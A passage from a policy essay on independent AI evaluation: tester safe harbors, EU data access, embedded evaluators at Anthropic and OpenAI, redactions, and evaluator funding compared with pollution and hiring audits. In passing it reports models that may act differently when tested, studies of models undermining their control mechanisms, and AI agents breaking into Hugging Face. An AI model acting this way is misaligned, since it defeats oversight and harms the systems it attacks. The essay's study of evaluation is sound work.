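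X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 for breach of contract and for violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, among other claims. The Center had published reports concluding that X facilitated hate speech and misinformation, according to Nayar's post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the Center for its speech. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeal judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be held liable for publishing true information. The appeal appeared to be undecided in early December 2026.

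The damages question also matters to people who test chatbots. X claimed to have lost tens of millions of dollars because advertisers withdrew after the reports came out, not because its posts had been collected. If a company could recover such losses from anyone who had broken its terms, a small nonprofit could go bankrupt over an accurate report.

Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, faces possible detention and deportation by the US government. In 2025, the government imposed visa bans on Ahmed and four Europeans, accusing them of working to censor speech or to burden American technology companies with regulation. Ahmed, who is British but a permanent US resident, sued to prevent both detention and deportation. Singh and Raymond (2026), in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, report that Judge Loretta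 Preska dismissed the suit on September 8, 2026. Preska wrote that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeal ruling left the court without jurisdiction. She kept an earlier order against detention in force for five business days. The Center asked for an extension, according to its *We will not be silenced* (2026). Without one, the protection would have ended in mid-September.

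Researchers did better in a separate case brought by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. The court's opinion, *CITR v Rubio* (2026), describes a policy that began with visa restrictions on foreigners said to be complicit in censoring Americans. The coalition argued that the policy had grown into a campaign against noncitizens who work on misinformation, fact-checking and content moderation. On July 14, 2026, the court suspended the policy while the case continued. The Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) lists a request to clarify that order as pending. The institute, which helped bring the suit, says fear of the policy has led some researchers to cut back their work or withdraw from public advocacy.

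These actions grew out of research on social media, but the Center also tests chatbots, and it could lose its chief executive whichever work caused offense. An AI company's promises could not protect a tester from such actions.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor would at least reduce the risk from the companies themselves. Raji and colleagues list legal immunity among the privileges that auditors in other fields may receive. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. A company that promised only not to sue could still end a test at any time by closing the tester's account.

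Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies implicitly threatened to ban people who demonstrated safety flaws. In February 2025, Stanford HAI reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major foundation model developer offered researchers comprehensive protection. It found that researchers could either wait for approval from access programs that did not respond, or go ahead without it and risk losing their accounts.

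Companies have been more willing to protect people who look for security flaws than people who look for other problems. IBM (2025), for example, defines good-faith research as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". That would cover someone who found a way to steal other users' conversations, but perhaps not someone who found that a chatbot encourages a girl to skip meals. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI described, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said legal protections should also explicitly cover bias, discrimination, toxicity and harmful outputs.

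HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, tried to fill this gap with a standard promise that any company can adopt. It announced this Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorized research and to support researchers if someone else does. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to the terms, explains that the protection covers tests for unintended outputs and for ways around safety measures. A company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection afterward.

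Those are good terms, but adoption is voluntary, and adopters don't have to open any more of their products to testing. HackerOne's guide lists General Motors and the US Postal Service among the organizations with a safe harbor for security research, but lists no adopters of the AI version.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects its outside red-teamers and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish security vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing. Coordination is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it suits an advocacy group less well if parents need a warning before the company is ready to discuss the problem.

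American law has not made up for the lack of voluntary promises. In October 2024, copyright officials declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because they thought researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. That reasoning was fair, but the decision gave testers no new protection.

### Data access under European law

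The EU has gone further by giving some researchers a right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act creates two kinds of access to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

Vetted researchers can get internal data, possibly including usage records. They apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which checks the application and sends the company a request. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors, or the company's measures against those risks. Detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

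The second kind of access covers data that are already public, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers at nonprofits can use it without belonging to a research organization, though they must meet most of the other conditions. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. A clause that an American company might cite against a nonprofit in a California court can therefore be unlawful in Europe.

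*Addressing the regulatory gap* criticized the act for not giving NGOs and journalists enough access to data. However, the act's preamble does allow civil society organizations to use the vetted route if they conduct scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. An evaluation nonprofit should have a fair chance of qualifying, but a group that mainly campaigns would probably do better to apply with a university.

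Whether Article 40 covers a chatbot depends on the service it is offered through. A chatbot inside a designated platform can fall under the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X deployed its chatbot Grok. A separate chatbot service is covered only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but Article 40 gives no right to its data until the Commission designates it. Smaller companion apps are not covered, even if teenagers confide in them more. The EU's AI Act gives researchers and civil society no comparable access to data.

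### Does breaking the terms make an evaluator illegitimate?

An evaluator agrees to a company's terms when it opens an account. If it then runs a test that those terms prohibit, and criticizes companies for breaking their promises, a company could argue that people should not trust an organization that treats its own agreements so lightly.

Breaking a developer's rules does not change an evaluation's findings. Whether the evaluator acted wrongly depends on whom the broken rule protects. A rule against collecting strangers' messages protects people who never agreed to take part in a study, and an evaluator that ignored it would wrong them. A rule against unsolicited safety testing mostly protects the company. It lets the company tell parents that a chatbot is safe for teenagers while forbidding them to check.

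A group that decides for itself which rules to ignore does become a judge in its own case. The best safeguard is for the evaluator to publish which terms it broke, why the test required breaking them, and how it limited the harm. Torney did much of this in answers to the Senate, naming the clauses the tests broke and asking for an exemption.

Covert testing for housing discrimination is a useful precedent. According to a passage quoted in *Addressing the regulatory gap*, government economists developed the original "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical test, a Black person and a white person with similar finances ask about the same apartment. Neither intends to rent it, so both deceive the landlord. By comparing the answers they get, they can check the landlord's claim that nothing is available, which a Black applicant could not do alone.

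In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a landlord who had falsely told her there were no vacancies. She could sue even though she had never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, regardless of race. The US government has since funded private groups to run such tests.

Chatbot testers lack the statutory support that housing testers have, and they usually have to accept a contract before they start. Their moral position is at least as good, because a housing tester wastes a rental agent's time, while a persona typed into a chatbot usually doesn't deceive a person. But if a company's staff review suspected emergencies, an invented suicidal teenager could distract them from a real one. Testers should run only as many of these cases as they need and tell the company soon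 afterward.

### Privacy and security

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict outside research. Facebook's privacy concerns in 2021 served its interests, but they had a real basis. An academic's personality quiz had earlier collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it, and the data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Chatbot logs can be even more sensitive, because they may contain a teenager's account of abuse or an eating disorder, and removing names would not always hide who wrote them. For many purposes, a company could protect its users by publishing totals or letting researchers run approved calculations without copying the conversations.

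These concerns are weak when testers use only invented personas and their own accounts, because the testing involves no one else's conversations.

Security is a harder problem because a tester can look just like an attacker. If 10,000 accounts try to get around a chatbot's safeguards in a month and 50 belong to researchers, a company that spares everyone who claims to be doing research would soon hear the same claim from the other 9,950. The company can reasonably suspend an account that asks for instructions to make a nerve agent before investigating further. It has much less reason to suspend one for checking whether the chatbot recommends a crisis line.

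Registering testers in advance would let a company tell them from other users, but it would also let the company treat them better. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted outside bodies, such as universities, could vouch for researchers. Such a body could hold the list of test accounts and confirm that an account belonged to a tester only after the company had flagged it. The company could still block dangerous requests while it waited for the answer, and it would not know in advance which accounts posing as teenagers belonged to testers.

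## Testing from inside by invitation

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their offices and letting them use some internal systems. Evaluators with this access can examine training records and unreleased models, which testers with ordinary accounts could not reach even by breaking the terms of service. In return, they accept the company's limits on what they may see and publish.

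Embedded evaluators and contractors are both outsiders who may work in the company's building, but an embedded evaluator, in the full sense of the term, reaches its own conclusions and can make them public. A contractor's client usually sets the question, pays for the answer and decides who reads it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot withdraw their access after an unwelcome finding, as an AI company can with evaluators it has invited. The evaluators are freer to publish what they find, since American bank supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential.

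### Apollo's case for embedding

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested advanced models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4 and lets outside teams apply their own methods. In 2025, METR went further by reviewing an Anthropic report on the risks of its models. METR drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, but Anthropic supplied all of this private evidence.

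Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

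Apollo's main example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the version outsiders usually receive, so even a perfect test of that version could not have caught it. This is a good argument for testing inside the company, at least for dangers that arise during development. However, Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made the argument.

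### The agreement at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company wants evaluators to examine that material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

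The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that "employee-like" access lets six METR staff use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Amodei's pledge in September gave embedded evaluators a broad role that includes checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended.

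Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. The company can still remove some of the evidence for them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's first reports from inside the company, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

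### The agreements at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the evaluators.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that control them or their successors. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward such behavior. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

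METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its agreement with OpenAI specifies the run, but METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Its staff get six weeks of access from early December, so its report cannot appear before about mid-January. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

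Goodfire's role is the closest to a contractor's. It will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz reasonably observes that this looks much like contract work, though it may be useful.

The terms are clearest for three of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
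|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | Anthropic set a broad role; METR makes its own estimates | The agreement lists four claims | The agreement covers OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI rules on extra access |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, for any non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
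| What the evaluator may publish | Its conclusions, without a company veto | Two reports, with limits on what it learns from staff | A report under its own editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
| When it ends | No end date; Amodei promised "ongoing" access | After four months | After six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

No law obliges either company to let its evaluators stay or to invite them back.

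OpenAI's rules on conversations are unusually restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee could not discuss a serious worry with Apollo without the company knowing about the conversation.

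Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because no one forced OpenAI to create it, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise, and the published terms support that conclusion.

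### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

METR published reports on Anthropic in October and November 2026 under different rules. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report, without employee-like access. They began the review before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. METR described its work as "relatively lightweight" and expected future engagements to have different terms.

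The November work went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. About nine of those eleven weeks came before the October announcement.

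METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The published version discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for broader conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

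Anthropic removed much from the November team's report, after giving up its veto, but nothing from the earlier review, which it could have blocked entirely. This is probably because the November team saw far more sensitive material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how freely an evaluator can speak, since a report may have none only because the evaluator never saw anything worth hiding.

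Readers did get some of the benefit of METR's access, including a finding that no one could have made by testing Claude only from outside. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version contained a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

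In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public still has to take much of the November assessment on trust. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how one laboratory sped up its research would help its competitors. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it, so other experts might have read it differently.

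This supports the argument that Ajeya Cotra makes in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If an evaluator applies a settled standard, its verdict is often enough for readers, but without such a standard they need the evidence so that they can argue about the method too.

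One compromise is to let more people see the full findings in confidence. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than giving them only to the managers responsible for the work, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure. A government institute would be a more independent reader.

### Checking the terms against AEF-1

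The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' own coordinating body, publishes a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for access, resources, analytic freedom and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic gives the strongest access. Evaluators at OpenAI receive the access their assignments require, which may be enough to answer a narrow question but is less likely to be enough to find a problem that nobody thought to include in the assignment. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and an evaluator who can only talk to approved people loses some of that help.

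Both companies provide workspace and equipment, and METR and Transluce take no fee for these assignments. The evaluators lack staff and time more than computing power. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, and the company they are evaluating has thousands of employees. Transluce's six weeks would be tight for a full assessment, though Transluce describes the pilot as only a beginning.

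The evaluators appear to have considerable freedom in their analysis. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Transluce controls the text of its own report. They have less freedom to choose what they analyze. An evaluator could report honestly on a training run in which nothing went wrong, while the worst behavior occurred in a run it was never assigned.

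The terms differ most on transparency. METR can tell readers when its findings depend on redacted evidence, and Apollo and Transluce have similar rights, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". But Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one such model. If that model behaved far worse than the released ones, the board's committee would learn the details, but the public would not. Dangers during internal use are a main reason for embedding evaluators, so this restriction is the agreement's most serious weakness.

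Following AEF-1 in its report will help Transluce's readers judge the work, but it will not improve the conditions of the evaluation. If an evaluator had too little time or the company refused an important request, readers should treat the evaluator's conclusions as tentative, even if the report fully discloses those limits.

### What an evaluator could lose

Embedded evaluation involves a trade that rests on three premises:

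1. Deeper access yields better evidence.
2. The developer grants that access and can withdraw it.
3. An evaluator that fears losing access may soften its findings.

If all three hold, an evaluator inside a company may know more than an outside evaluator but be less willing to disclose it.

The first premise is true only of evaluators who know how to use their access. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes the usual objection in its title. Suppose a company opens ten million training transcripts to an evaluator, and a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000. An evaluator who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing any misbehavior, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. If the evaluator reports that it had access to every transcript and found nothing, readers may be more reassured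 than they should be.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded evaluations are especially hard to repeat because another group would first need an invitation.

The second premise is true, since the companies chose the evaluators and the terms. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay in which Amodei made the pledge, presents embedding evaluators as the key step in verifying that companies keep promises to slow down. A company could break such a promise and remove the evaluator at the same time, although the removal would be a warning.

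The third premise can hold even if an evaluator is neither greedy nor timid. Suppose an evaluator expects to write ten more useful reports from inside a company, and thinks that publishing a harsh finding would raise its chance of losing access from 5 to 25 percent. If it published the finding, it would lose two future reports on average. An evaluator that cared only about public safety might therefore choose milder words, and might even be right to do so if the finding were minor.

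METR's record offers some evidence that invited evaluators do not soften their criticism. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It objected in particular to the company's use of a staff survey, which it considered weak evidence about overall risk. Anthropic gave METR deeper access later that year.

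The companies' reviews before publication have also not changed METR's conclusions, as far as its disclosures show. METR (2025) reported one material edit to its review of OpenAI's safety testing for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of a paper because it considered drafts confidential. METR also kept its conclusions about GPT-5 after a similar review.

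This record is encouraging, but it cannot rule out that METR softened its criticisms. The public can see the criticisms METR published but not those it considered and dropped. An evaluator may also avoid a subject entirely, leaving no findings to soften. The real test will come when an evaluator finds something that could delay a profitable release, which would cost the company much more than a poorly supported report about a risk that METR agrees is low.

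In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" because METR is too close to Anthropic's staff, it is too small, it is not financially independent, and Anthropic can remove it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client would usually have to step aside.

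METR describes a weaker rule of reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest. In a field this small, a rule as strict as an accountant's might exclude many of the people able to do the work. But disclosure only warns readers about a conflict, and METR could also keep staff with close personal ties to Anthropic off its assessments of the company.

Gyges is also right about scale. METR has about 35 employees, and six of them cannot watch everything that happens at Anthropic. Gyges objects, too, that METR accepts free tokens from AI companies, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars, and has donors with investments in Anthropic. The essay goes too far when it predicts that METR could not meaningfully "even *record*" what Anthropic was doing. Seven weeks later, METR published an estimate of Anthropic's speed and showed that the company's public statement had been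 less informative than its private one.

Gyges's argument about power is much harder to answer. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot make it do anything, and a company can respond to embarrassment by not renewing the invitation. Gyges suspects that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was meant to head off real regulation. He infers this motive mostly from the weakness of the arrangement, but haste or a shortage of qualified evaluators could equally explain that weakness. The comparison is still misleading, and lawmakers should not treat METR's presence as a substitute for supervision.

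Companies could reduce an evaluator's fear of losing access without giving up control of their secrets. They could promise access for a fixed period, such as three years, and agree to explain publicly if they ended it early. They could also invite several evaluators to examine the same question. OpenAI has four evaluators but gave them mostly separate subjects, so if one softened its findings, the others might not notice.

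### What the evaluators are not looking at

The evaluators at OpenAI will initially focus on models "during training and internal use". METR's two reviews of Anthropic covered misalignment and the pace of research. These subjects also affect the public, since a deceptive model could end up in a popular product, but none of this work measures what happens to people who use ChatGPT or Claude today.

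*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that evaluation on the companies' terms reinforces "a narrow, developer-centered purpose". It also proposes that a finding apply only to the version, setting and users that the evaluator examined. By that rule, a good result for OpenAI's monitoring of its training would be almost no help to a school deciding whether to let 13-year-olds use ChatGPT.

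Embedded access could be useful for questions about users. An evaluator inside OpenAI could help settle the company's dispute with the Youth AI Safety Institute over crisis hotlines by calculating the referral rate for each subject from real conversations. It could also count how often parents received an alert once their accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and neither calculation would require publishing teenagers' messages.

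That work would need different people from METR's technical staff. A company could invite a child safety group and a few psychiatrists to work beside its data staff for a month. The group would face the same limits on publication as METR, so it should also keep testing from ordinary accounts, because OpenAI cannot redact those findings.

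## Who pays the evaluator

Much of the money for AI evaluation comes from the companies being evaluated. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, helps fund the Youth AI Safety Institute. METR charges neither Anthropic nor OpenAI for its embedded work but relies on large donors. Government institutes rely on budgets that ministers and legislators set.

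### Money, control and closeness

An evaluator is financially independent if no finding could cost it income it needs. Brundage and colleagues set a similar goal for future auditors of advanced AI, whose access and finances should be "secure regardless of findings". In January 2026, they judged that evaluators still depended on AI companies' goodwill.

Editorial independence is control over what to test, how to judge it and what to publish. A newspaper has it if its owner never interferes with the reporting, but the paper will still close if the owner stops paying. A testing firm with hundreds of clients can have the opposite problem. It could afford to lose any one of them, but its contracts might let each client keep a bad report secret.

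Personal or intellectual closeness is also a separate matter. A wealthy retired engineer could test her former employer's chatbot without pay and publish whatever she liked, but she might still go easy on old friends, or overlook a danger because she learned from them what counts as dangerous.

Evaluators can also depend on a company's cooperation without taking its money. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research nonprofit Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat", though it could be one for an evaluator embedded in a company.

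### Why payment might bias a result

The usual argument against letting a company pay its own evaluator has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The payer prefers some results to others.
2. The payer can stop paying.
3. The evaluator knows this.
4. The evaluator therefore has a reason to produce the results the payer prefers.

How much a payer cares which result a test gives depends on what the test is for. A developer that wants to find faults before a launch has good reason to want the truth, but one that wants a certificate to show customers would rather pass. Someone who donates to a group because they fear AI may be disappointed by a reassuring report, so advocacy groups, like commercial auditors, can have funders who prefer a particular result.

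A payer who threatens to withdraw has less influence over an evaluator that has many funders or has already received the money. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required clients to pay upfront. Clients could no longer threaten to withhold a fee over a bad rating, but a disappointed client could still choose another agency next time.

Evaluators have a motive to favor whoever pays them, and credit ratings offer some evidence that they act on it. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

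### The Gujarat experiment

Stronger evidence comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) designed it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

In 1996, a court introduced a system that required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

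Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system and left the rest under the old one:

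| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements by other engineers | None that affected the auditor | A random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29 percent | About 6 percent |

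To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of those plants near the end of the second year, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones.

Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. They faced the greatest risk from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

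Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The study's most useful lesson for AI is probably that an evaluator's integrity may matter less than what happens to it after an unwelcome report.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package. They argue that each reform depended on the others. A plant could have bribed its assigned auditor if there had been no repeat measurements, and auditors could still have won business with a reputation for leniency if they had not been assigned at random. The researchers also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

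AI evaluation could adopt the central pool more easily than the repeat measurements. A second engineer can return to a factory within two weeks and measure the same chimney against the same legal limit, but a second evaluator cannot check a judgment like "unsafe for teenagers" by repeating a measurement. Repeat checks would work better for narrower findings, such as how often a chatbot names a crisis hotline in response to a fixed set of prompts.

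### Auditors that the company hires

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an audit can go wrong when the audited company controls it, even if the auditor is honest. Since July 2023, the city has enforced the law, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor must not have helped build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or the tool's vendor, but the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

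For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, and outsiders cannot check, so the missing documents do not mean that the other employers broke it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of noncompliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

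Too few audits have been published to show whether payment made the auditors lenient. A more basic weakness is that employers can see their audit results before deciding whether the law covers their tools. Suppose 100 employers commission honest audits, and 20 learn that their tools select far fewer women than men. If those 20 decide that the law does not cover them and publish nothing, job applicants will see only the 80 reassuring reports. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as an audit requirement that was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

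Illinois will also let companies choose their own auditors. A law signed in July 2026 will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits starting in 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is voluntary and much larger than anything in the hiring-audit market. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work that includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. For each company, that averages at least $200 million a year, or about 24 times METR's operating budget for 2025, though an investment in capacity is not a fee.

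Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic's announcement describes pooled or government funding as better. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that a policy framework Anthropic published earlier in the year already supported pooled funding, along with safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic deserves credit for acknowledging the problem, but doing so does not change Accenture's incentives.

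Accenture's size does not guarantee its independence from Anthropic. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so losing Anthropic as a client would hardly affect the firm, but the partners who manage a client's business often depend on that client. Enron, the energy company, paid its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000. That was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen still approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

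More than half of Enron's payments to Andersen were for work other than auditing. Accenture also has business with Anthropic beyond evaluation. In December 2025, the two companies formed a group to help corporate clients adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as its evaluation contract. Accenture could reduce this conflict by keeping the evaluators' pay and promotion separate from the business that sells Claude, and by publishing the contract terms under which Anthropic can end the evaluation.

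### The Youth AI Safety Institute's funders

*Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) puts the institute's budget at $20 million a year. Its funders include the Walton Family Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, several wealthy financiers, and three funders the institute calls "industry-related": Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The institute's website lists the funders but not how much each one gives.

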